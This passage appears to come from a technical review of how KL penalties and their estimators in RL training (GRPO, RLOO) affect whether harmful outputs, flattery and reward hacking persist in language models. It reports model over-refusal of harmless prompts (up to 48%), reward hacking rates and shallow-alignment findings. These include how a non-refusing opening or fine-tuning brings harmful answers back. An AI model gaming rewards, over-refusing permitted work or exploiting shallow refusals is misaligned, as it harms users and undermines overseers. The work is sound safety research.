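| Model | Harmful responses, before | After GRPO | Persistence | Harmless prompts refused, before | After GRPO |
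|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 111% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 77% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 53% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 25% | 0.4% | 25.6% |

The increase on Qwen3-4B is weak evidence that GRPO makes models less safe. It comes entirely from one benchmark, StrongREJECT, where harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Harmful responses fell on the other two benchmarks, and on Qwen3-8B they fell on all three. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, harmful behaviour fell by three-quarters, but the model began refusing a quarter of harmless prompts. Even a KL weight of 1.0 therefore did not prevent a new unwanted behaviour.

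Tied rewards could explain why so much harmful behaviour survived on Qwen3-8B, but only if the behaviour was concentrated on certain prompts. If the model responded harmfully 26% of the time on every prompt, about 91% of groups would contain both harmful and safe responses, giving GRPO plenty to learn from. The preliminary finding that half the groups were entirely unsafe suggests that such concentration occurs.

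Ties are probably not the whole explanation. On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also tried three GRPO variants designed to deal with vanishing signals. All three ended with a slightly higher average safety error (16.1% to 16.5%) than plain GRPO (15.5%).

### Supervised answers and an extra penalty on harmless prompts

The proposed remedy, Beacon, has four parts. For harmful prompts, it trains the model directly on written safe answers, which provide a training signal even when every sampled response is unsafe. It keeps only the three-quarters of response pairs whose scores differ most. It scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone, but takes usefulness and honesty into account for harmless prompts. It also adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts to keep the policy close to the model from before safety training.

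Beacon cut the average safety error to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B and 6.3% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, and no model refused more than 1.2% of harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty they call "benign-only KL anchoring" to the ordinary KL penalty in GRPO. The ordinary penalty still applies to harmful prompts, with a weight of 1.0. Harmless prompts get both penalties, each with that same weight.

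An ablation on Qwen3-8B, which removed parts of Beacon in turn, isolates this second penalty:

| Version of Beacon | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra KL penalty, no separate scoring | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| Extra KL penalty only | 7.8% | 80.0% |
| Separate scoring only | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| Both | 1.2% | 80.6% |

The extra penalty reduced refusals with or without separate scoring. Adding it to the version that already had separate scoring also lowered the safety error slightly, from 2.3% to 1.9%. That error is hard to interpret because it cannot be the same average as in the main results. In the first row of the table, refusals alone would add 3.6 points to that average, but the reported error is only 2.4%. The reduction in refusals is clearer, and it shows a KL penalty preserving good behaviour on prompts where the reference model already behaved well.

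The evidence for the supervised answers is more mixed. Removing them from the full method raised the reported safety error from 1.9% to 4.7%, so they seem to help. Chen and colleagues also credit them with raising the share of safe samples on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but the version with the separate scoring and the extra KL penalty reached 50% without them.

None of these experiments shows whether the KL penalty caused harmful behaviour to persist. Chen and colleagues switched the extra penalty on and off, but they did not vary the strength of either penalty or remove the ordinary one from harmful prompts. Their first theorem does not involve the KL term, so ties would stall learning even with β at zero. They also did not test the entropy bonus separately, although they attribute the growing variety of unsafe responses to it in their second theorem. A run with λ_KL at zero on harmful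 prompts and everything else unchanged would show how much the penalty contributes to the persistence of harmful behaviour.

### Stalling with and without a penalty

For rare behaviour, a small experiment comes closer to separating the two causes. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Even without a KL penalty, standard RL reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely reduced it further. As swear words became less likely, the policy sampled them less often, so the reward had fewer chances to lower their probability.

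Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.1 or 1 barely changed the results, and Zhao and colleagues raised it to 10 to make a difference visible. Sampling, rather than the penalty, was therefore the main obstacle over most of this range. These penalty strengths do not transfer directly to other runs, because the classifier's scores have their own scale.

Their remedy trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then directly lowers the policy's probability of producing them. Without a KL penalty, this removed much more of the swearing without lowering average reward. With a penalty, the best policy still swears occasionally, so once training has converged, any further reduction in swearing must lower the score on the combined objective.

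The KL penalty seems to matter more when the policy has to move far from the reference model. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) took a small model pretrained on arithmetic with numbers of up to seven digits and used RL to train it on eight-digit numbers. Under the standard penalty, the probability of a correct answer often fell back to its initial level. Relaxing the penalty on critical tokens raised that probability and kept it high. The two runs differed only in the form of the penalty, which supports the paper's view that the pull toward the reference model probably caused the declines.

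## How the penalty is estimated, and why the estimator changes what is removed

Training code usually estimates the KL penalty in J from sampled tokens instead of computing it exactly. Some common ways of estimating it make training reduce a different divergence, or none at all. The choice of estimator can therefore change how much unwanted behaviour remains, even with the same reward, β and reference model.

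Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. However, the divergence splits into one term per token, and code can calculate each term exactly by comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This still covers only the responses that the policy sampled, and Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that it takes a great deal of memory. Most code instead uses only the probabilities that the two models give the sampled token.

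### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. (This r is a ratio, not the reward.) John Schulman, one of the developers of PPO, described three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

All three are zero when the two models give the token the same probability. In a one-token version of the flattery example, the reference model flatters 20% of the time, the policy flatters 5% of the time, and the true KL is 0.094 nats.

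| Estimator | Flattering token (r = 4) | Honest token (r = 0.84) | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −1.386 | 0.172 | 0.094 |
| k2 | 0.961 | 0.015 | 0.062 |
| k3 | 1.614 | 0.014 | 0.094 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages are correct. They agree because r averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, so the extra r − 1 in k3 adds nothing on average. k2 is biased, and here it comes out a third too low. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1 from one sample to the next, which helped to make it popular. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that this advantage can vanish when the two models differ a lot. In the flattery example, k3 already varies slightly more than k1.

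All three estimators are in use. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces k1 to early work such as InstructGPT. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) lists Kimi k1.5 as using k2 and DeepSeekMath as using k3.

### An unbiased value can give the wrong gradient

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an unbiased value does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. Write s for ∇ ln π, the direction in which the weights must move to make the sampled token more likely. The weights affect the average of an estimator k in two ways: they change the value of k for a given token, and they change how often the policy samples that token. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

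∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · s]

Putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. If the penalty is in the reward instead, RL treats it as a plain number and multiplies it by s, which gives only the second part.

Two averages are enough to work out what each set-up does. The first is the average of s, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1:

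E[s] = Σ π · (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The second is the average of r · s, where the policy's probability cancels and leaves the reference model's:

E[r · s] = Σ π_ref · ∇ ln π = −∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The target is the gradient of the reverse KL term in J. Differentiating Σ π · ln(π / π_ref) gives Σ ∇π · ln(π / π_ref) + Σ ∇π. The last sum is zero, so this gradient equals E[−ln r · s].

With k1 in the reward, the update multiplies s by −ln r, which matches the target exactly.

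With k1 in the loss, the gradient of −ln r is just s, because the reference model's probabilities do not depend on the policy's weights. The average of s is zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not pull the policy toward the reference model, however large β is. The logged KL would still be correct, so a developer watching it would see nothing wrong with the estimator.

With k2 in the loss, the chain rule gives ln r · ∇ ln r. Since ∇ ln r = −s, this equals −ln r · s, which is again the target. So k2 has the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward are equivalent when the samples come from the current policy.

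k3 in the loss is GRPO's usual form. Its gradient is (1 − r) · s, which averages to −E[r · s], or ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π). Training therefore reduces the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental (they use the name "reverse KL" for what is here the forward KL). They show that k1 + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any number λ, but that its gradient in the loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient. All the anchoring comes from a term that was meant to reduce noise.

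These results assume that the current policy generated the samples, but training code often reuses samples after the policy has changed. PPO corrects for this when the penalty is in the reward, but Liu and colleagues note that implementations usually omit the correction when the penalty is in the loss.

### How much flattery each divergence leaves

Suppose a single token decides whether a response is flattering. The reference model flatters 20% of the time, honest responses earn 1, flattering ones earn 0, and β = 0.1. Under reverse KL, the odds rule leaves 0.001% flattery. For forward KL, Tang and Munos give the best policy as

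π\*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y))

where λ is now the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here that means

(0.1 × 0.8) / (λ − 1) + (0.1 × 0.2) / λ = 1

Multiplying out gives λ² − 1.1λ + 0.02 = 0. The larger solution, 1.0815, is the valid one because the smaller would make the probability of honesty negative. The probability of flattery is 0.02 / 1.0815, or about 1.8%. Persistence is therefore about 9% under forward KL and 0.006% under reverse KL.

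The gap arises because the two penalties weight rare tokens differently. When flattery has fallen to 0.1%, r is 200, and each sampled flattering token pulls the policy back with a weight of ln 200, or 5.3, under reverse KL and 199 under k3 in the loss. The k3 weight grows as fast as flattery becomes rarer, so the average pull does not shrink.

The same calculation for other values of β, and for a reference model that flatters 99% of the time, gives these rates of flattery after training:

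| β | From 20%, reverse KL | From 20%, forward KL | From 99%, reverse KL | From 99%, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 7.0% | 93% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 3.4% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.45% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.20% | practically 0 | 0.99% |

These rates come from the formulas, not from training runs. Once β is small, halving it only halves the remaining flattery under forward KL, whereas under reverse KL the remainder shrinks exponentially. Forward KL is therefore another possible explanation for unwanted behaviour that survives a weak penalty. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, flattery should be unobservable under reverse KL but would remain in 0.2% of responses under forward KL.

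Forward KL sometimes removes more of an unwanted behaviour than reverse KL does, leaving less flattery when the flaw is dominant and β is 0.2 or more. In that case the policy has to make a rare kind of response common, and k3 in the loss only weakly opposes that change. Its weight, 1 − r, can never exceed 1, however far the policy's probability rises above the reference model's, while the weight under reverse KL keeps growing.

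That ceiling is a disadvantage when the rare behaviour is new and unwanted. Suppose the behaviour in the earlier case, which has a reference rate of 0.01% and earns one unit more reward than the alternatives, is reward hacking. Under forward KL it reaches 1% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1, compared with 0.03% and 69% under reverse KL. In this example, GRPO's usual penalty is weaker against new reward hacking, and in the first example it preserves more of an old minority flaw.

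### The effect of GRPO's normalisation

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which widens the reward gap as flattery becomes rare. It does not divide the KL term in the loss, so dividing the rewards has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation.

In the one-token example with β = 0.1, normalising within very large groups would reduce flattery to about 0.04% instead of 1.8%, while groups of eight would leave about 0.7%. Small groups remove less because a group with one flattering response in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, so dividing by it gives only a modest boost, and groups without flattery have no reward gradient. Both normalised results are still far above the 0.001% from the odds rule.

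Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the division makes the normalised reward depend only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the gap. So if only flattery affects the reward, doubling the deduction for flattery would not remove any more of it. They also give an example in which normalised GRPO, with its penalty changed to reverse KL, may have more than one stable policy.

### When one token changes what comes later

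The one-token example leaves out an effect that matters in longer responses. An early token changes which tokens follow, so it also changes the KL divergence that builds up later. In the full reverse-KL gradient, the weight on the token at position t is

−(ln r_t + ln r_{t+1} + … + ln r_T)

where T is the last position. A token-by-token loss with k2 keeps only −ln r_t. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient. k3 in the loss departs further from the target, because it compares the models by forward KL at each token but takes the preceding text from the policy. A true forward KL for whole responses would take that text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 update is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses. The 1.8% figure therefore applies only to behaviour that a single token decides.

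The terms missing from a token-level loss could increase or reduce the persistence of unwanted behaviour. Suppose the reference model often opens with praise, and the policy has learned to follow praise with frank criticism, which the reference model rarely does. The full gradient penalises the opening for that later divergence, so it discourages the praise. A token-level loss compares only the two models' probabilities for the opening. If training has instead changed what follows an honest opening, the full gradient discourages the honest opening and favours the praise.

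Tang and Munos tested several of these gradients. In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, k3 in the loss led the policy towards the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the policy drifted away from the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on maths problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL. Tang and Munos suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the KL hardly mattered.

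That explanation does not cover removing a minority flaw. Removing the 20% flattery completely gives a reverse KL of only 0.22 nats but an infinite forward KL. The average reward differs little, at 0.98 for the forward-KL optimum and almost 1 for the reverse-KL optimum. Two penalties can therefore give similar trade-offs between reward and KL but very different rates of a rare behaviour.

Differences between the estimators were easier to see when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

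### Comparisons of accuracy and stability

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of k1 and k3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their RL method, RLOO, compares each response with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Set-up | Divergence that the average update reduces | Result |
|---|---|---|
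| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Llama unstable at every β except 0.1; Qwen unstable at some values |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

For Qwen with k1 in the loss, a caption in the paper lists β = 0.1 among the unstable runs, but the text lists it among the stable ones.

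The formulas offer a plausible explanation for the collapse when k3 is in the reward. When flattery has fallen from 20% to 5%, k3 is 1.61 for a flattering token and 0.014 for an honest one. Subtracting β · k3 from the reward therefore penalises flattery more heavily because it has become rare, which makes it rarer still. That may be welcome for flattery, but it also happens to any useful token whose probability has dropped well below the reference model's. Shah and colleagues themselves suggest that the gradient's high bias and variance may be the cause.

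k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss, the other stable set-up. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. Llama's gains were 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences. Lower values of β gave better results in both set-ups. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL penalty did best.

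The comparison changes two things at once. Using k1 in the reward applies reverse KL and accounts for later tokens, while using k3 in the loss applies forward KL and ignores them. Using the same β also does not guarantee that the two penalties constrain the policy equally. The accuracy gains therefore do not establish which difference mattered.

Shah and colleagues tracked the forward KL between the reference model and Qwen on maths and biology questions during training, and it stayed lower with k3 in the loss. This fits the prediction that k3 in the loss keeps more of the reference model's behaviour, but the measurement does not separate unwanted behaviour from the rest.

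Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as penalties in the loss, using GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with β = 0.5. The k1 run was almost indistinguishable from a run without a penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. Both k2 and k3 kept the reward lower, and k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did.

The advice to put k1 in the reward may not apply to GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a KL penalty to GRPO's reward on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the contrast with Shah and colleagues' results, because it can magnify small KL differences when the task rewards tie. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same combined score, so it loses information about which tokens diverged.

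### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction for GRPO is to replace k3 with k2 in the loss, as Liu and colleagues recommend. The training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Zhang and Ba obtain the same average gradient by multiplying k3 by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor equals 1, so the value does not change, but differentiating it restores the missing part of the gradient. All three corrections give the reverse-KL gradient for each token but ignore each token's effect on later tokens.

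Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, adds the later terms. It normalises the task rewards first, then subtracts β times the sum of k1 from the current token to the end of the response. They tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 16 attempts. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 64% of the problems with FRPO, compared with 51% with the usual penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the usual penalty, solving 47% compared with 41% with FRPO.

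Zhang and Ba disagree about the value of the later terms, arguing that penalising early tokens for everything that follows does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their estimator calculates the KL exactly over the most likely tokens (32 in the main runs) and samples one more token to represent the rest. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine, with a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference model. The forward-KL version answered 42.3% of questions correctly and the reverse-KL version 36.4%. The reverse-KL version reached 42.5% when they added a term that shifts probability towards less likely tokens, so forward KL may have helped by keeping the policy's output varied. A developer who switches to reverse KL to remove a flaw could lose some of that variety.

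None of these comparisons measured how much of an unwanted behaviour remained. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did measure an unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, but studied how to prevent it. It used a KL penalty to preserve a model's reference persona (the character it shows under a given system prompt) while the model learned from a reward it could exploit. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can block new reward hacking, but it does not compare k1, k2 and k3 or start from a model that already hacks rewards.

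A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with k2 in the loss and one with k3, on a behaviour with a known reference rate and reward gap. In the one-token example without normalisation, 1,000 responses from each trained model should contain about 18 flattering ones with k3 and almost certainly none with k2.

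## Measurements of where the penalty falls along a response

The objective J does not require the KL penalty to fall evenly across a response, which can be thousands of tokens long. If a few tokens determine whether a response is harmful, a policy can remove nearly all the harm by changing those tokens and otherwise copying the reference model. Comparisons of chat models with their base models show roughly this pattern. Results vary more for models that reason before answering.

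### How the divergence adds up over tokens

The log-ratio between two models' probabilities for a response is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the prefix, the part of the response before position t. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, and E is the average over prefixes sampled from the policy.

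The KL therefore does not depend on how the policy would continue from prefixes it never writes. If it never begins a response with "Sure", for example, changing what it would write after "Sure" does not change the KL.

### Why changing the opening is cheap

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their harmful test requests. If that rate held for every request, eliminating harmful answers would require a KL divergence from the base model of at least −ln(1 − 0.686), or 1.16 nats.

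The chain rule shows where in the response this cost falls. For any prefix, let V be the probability that the reference model would finish it harmlessly. The cheapest harmless policy is the reference model with its harmful responses filtered out. At each position, this policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by V after that token, divided by V before it. The log-ratio at the token is therefore

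ln(V after) − ln(V before)

The two models differ only at tokens that change V, the chance of a harmless ending. If the first token determines whether the ending is harmless, V rises from 0.314 to 1 at that token. The whole KL divergence of 1.16 nats then falls on it, and the probabilities of later tokens don't need to change.

When Qi and colleagues started the same base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. In a response that begins this way, V rises from 0.314 to 0.979 during the opening, which accounts for 1.14 nats. The rest of the response adds 0.02 nats.

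A policy could instead keep its compliant openings and refuse a sentence later, but its KL divergence from the base model would be larger. If the base model switches to refusing in one of every 100 responses that begin by complying, a policy that always switches adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each such response. About 69% of responses begin by complying, so the average over all responses is about 3.2 nats.

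However, the best policy under a KL penalty would still switch to a harmless continuation after a bad opening, because the odds rule applies to every prefix as well as to whole responses. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of harm become 99 × exp(−10), and the policy switches more than 99% of the time. But training only weakly reinforces this behaviour. If one response in 1,000 opens badly, never switching lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, and few samples contain the mistake.

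### Chat models compared with base models

The first measurement came from Qi and colleagues, who paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer written by another model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, they calculated the KL divergence between the chat model and its pretrained base model at every token position in those answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later, and they concluded that safety training had produced most of its KL divergence in those early tokens.

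They also tested how much an opening matters by supplying one to the pretrained models, which had received no safety training:

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal. The chat models produce refusal openings on their own. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When a chat model's response does not open with a refusal, the unwanted behaviour often returns.

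The stock phrases move the model further from the base model than avoiding harmful responses requires. The harmless policy with the lowest KL divergence would keep the base model's own mixture of harmless responses, which might include warnings, changes of subject and refusals in many wordings. If only 1% of the base model's responses opened with a particular phrase, a policy that always used it would have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 1.16 for the policy that kept the mixture.

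These results do not isolate the effect of a KL penalty in RL, because a chat model differs from its pretrained model by every later stage of training, including supervised fine-tuning and learning a conversational format. The chat models also did not write the harmful answers, so the measured terms are not the ones in the chain rule. At later positions, the measurement shows how a chat model would continue a text it would almost never produce. A low value there means safety training barely changed that continuation, but it is weak evidence about the penalty the model would incur on its own responses.

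Another experiment in the paper did use the trained model's own responses. Qi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to undo a chat model's refusals, then compared the result with the original model. The divergence was again largest in the first few tokens. This training had no KL penalty, so the divergence can peak early without one.

### Why the early tokens change most

The small penalty for changing an opening is therefore only one possible explanation. Two papers offer explanations based on gradients instead. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base theirs on the fact that a base model readily continues a refusal once it has begun. Supervised fine-tuning raises a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is close to 1 throughout the rest of a refusal, the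 model has little left to learn beyond the opening.

They prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The same reasoning should carry over to RL, which multiplies the same log-probability gradients by a score for the response. But their proof assumes that p approaches 1, and in their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it levelled off at around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work. At that value, the push on a typical later token is still about half the maximum, so this effect alone could make the push on early tokens at most about twice as strong as on later ones.

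Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the training signal weakens later in a response. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so their parameters receive gradients from many loss terms, while a late token contributes little beyond its own loss term. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured a KL divergence between the aligned and base models of about 1.8 nats early in the response and about 0.5 later.

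Bach and colleagues support their claim of incomplete learning by counting "base-favoured tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. This count is weak evidence because probabilities add up to 1, so training that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable, and those then count as base-favoured. The count also fell along the response, from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts, and most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. For this count, they paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

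Their intervention is more informative. As the aligned model generated each token, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured, which kept the KL between 6 and 10 nats throughout the response. The rate at which harmful behaviour returned after the opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Performance on most other benchmarks changed by a point or less, though it fell by almost five points on one. Divergence late in a response can therefore suppress the old behaviour, regardless of why training did not produce that divergence.

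Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of divergence in early positions to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In RL the policy generates its own examples, but once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a response that starts harmfully and needs to change course. To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals. The divergence from the unaligned model then extended to later positions, and the harmful behaviour was often harder to bring back.

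That result is good evidence for the data explanation, but it is not evidence against Lyu and colleagues' argument. A base model gives a sudden change of course a low probability, so their argument also predicts a strong gradient at that point. The result also does not show how much a KL penalty adds. Measuring this would require training the same model on the same reward at several values of β, then comparing the divergence at each position, both on the policy's own responses and after openings it has learned to avoid.

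### Models that reason before they answer

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of RL because it compares the same model before and after GRPO training, with the same system prompt. The models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, first assess the user's intent, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. In this format, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, where the response branches, rather than at the first token, and faded during the reply.

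Two further results fit the branching argument. Even before training, the reply was safe whenever the researchers fixed the decision as a refusal. A version of the method that applies the reward's gradient only to tokens before the reply still changed the model's replies.

With a reward that simply checked the written decision, the average rate of unsafe replies in multi-turn conversations fell from 33.7% to 9.6% on Llama, so 28% of the original rate persisted. On Qwen it fell from 28.2% to 6.6%, so 23% persisted. Persistence was much higher on conversations from human testers, at 75% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. The models' general ability hardly changed, but they refused more harmless requests. On one test, these refusals rose from 8.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 14.8% to 26.4% on Qwen.

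*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but stayed low on general data. It trained reasoning models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters with GRPO, after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on 100 prompts.

The reward is a likely reason. It separately scores whether the model recognises the danger during its reasoning, avoids harmful content, keeps its reasoning and answer consistent, and gives useful advice, so tokens in many parts of a response can change the score. When Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO and a single safety score, the share of responses with safe reasoning rose only from 25% to 27%, compared with 78% under the full method.

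The penalty was also weak, with β at 0.001 for all but the largest model, which used 0.01. If a policy differs from its reference by 0.05 nats at each of 2,000 tokens, the total is 100 nats, but at β = 0.001 this lowers the objective by only 0.1. A penalty that weak does little to discourage changes spread over many tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A larger drawback was that wrongful refusals rose from 5% to 48% of harmless prompts, and adding harmless examples to the training reduced them only to 22%. The supervised stage came before RL, so the measured divergence is not due to RL alone.

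Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy that had received a safety instruction, using 500 harmful examples and the uninstructed model's own responses. The divergence between the two models spiked in the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. It was also concentrated on particular words, including "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks that begin a structured answer.

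This comparison involves no training, so it shows at which tokens a safety instruction changes the model's preferences. It need not conflict with the findings of Sun and colleagues, who rewarded a new way of reasoning as well as a different decision. The studies also differ in model size and training method, so they cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the reward, the response format or the penalty.

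### Relaxing the penalty where the reference model is uncertain

If a few tokens decide the outcome, a developer could weaken the penalty there and keep it strong elsewhere. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* does this for the small arithmetic model whose progress under the standard penalty often reversed. It defines a critical token as one where an error almost always ruins the final answer and where the pretrained model is much less certain than elsewhere. For example, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits may drop a digit when copying an eight-digit number.

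The method multiplies the penalty at each token by Cᵏ, where C is the reference model's certainty:

C = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and H_max is its largest possible value. The certainty C is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when every token is equally likely. For the seven-digit model, certainty on critical tokens was 0.13 lower than on the rest, where it was close to 1. With k = 150, as in the main experiment, a certainty of 0.87 gives a weight of practically zero, while a certainty of 0.999 gives 0.86.

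The main comparison shows a clear advantage over the standard penalty. In a broader test with nine random seeds, the advantage was slight for k from 10 to 500, and the error margins were wide. Training showed signs of instability at k = 1,000. Performance dropped sharply at k = 10,000, where even a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.00005, so the penalty disappears almost everywhere. The evidence comes from one 85-million-parameter model doing addition, a task with unusually few uncertain tokens.

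Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that decide an unwanted behaviour could make that behaviour much rarer. Suppose one token decides whether a response flatters, the reference model flatters 99% of the time, Δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A uniform penalty leaves flattery at 93%. If the developer cuts the penalty on the deciding token to a tenth, so that its effective β is 0.05, flattery falls to about two responses in ten million, while the full penalty still protects the rest of the response.

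The reference model's certainty is a poor guide to where the penalty should be relaxed, however, because the model is certain about its dominant flaws. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and k = 150, the penalty gets a weight of 0.002 at a token where the model flatters 20% of the time. Where it flatters 99% of the time, the weight is 0.49, which lowers flattery only from 93% under the full penalty to 63%. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* acknowledges that its method does not address overconfidence in the pretrained model.

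Relaxing the penalty at a branching point also weakens its protection against new unwanted behaviour. The reward hacking in the earlier example has a rate of 0.01% in the reference model. If it starts at such a token, its rate rises to 0.07% at β = 0.5, and to nearly 100% if the penalty there is cut to a tenth.

### Penalising only safety-related tokens

Other methods select tokens by their connection with safety. Qi and colleagues selected them by position. They limited how far later fine-tuning could shift a chat model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response, which made its refusals more durable.

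In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected tokens from the vocabulary by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on safe replies to harmful questions. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability rose most, on average, from the base model to the instruct model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Raising the scores of all 50 tokens in the base model cut its rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed the rate little.

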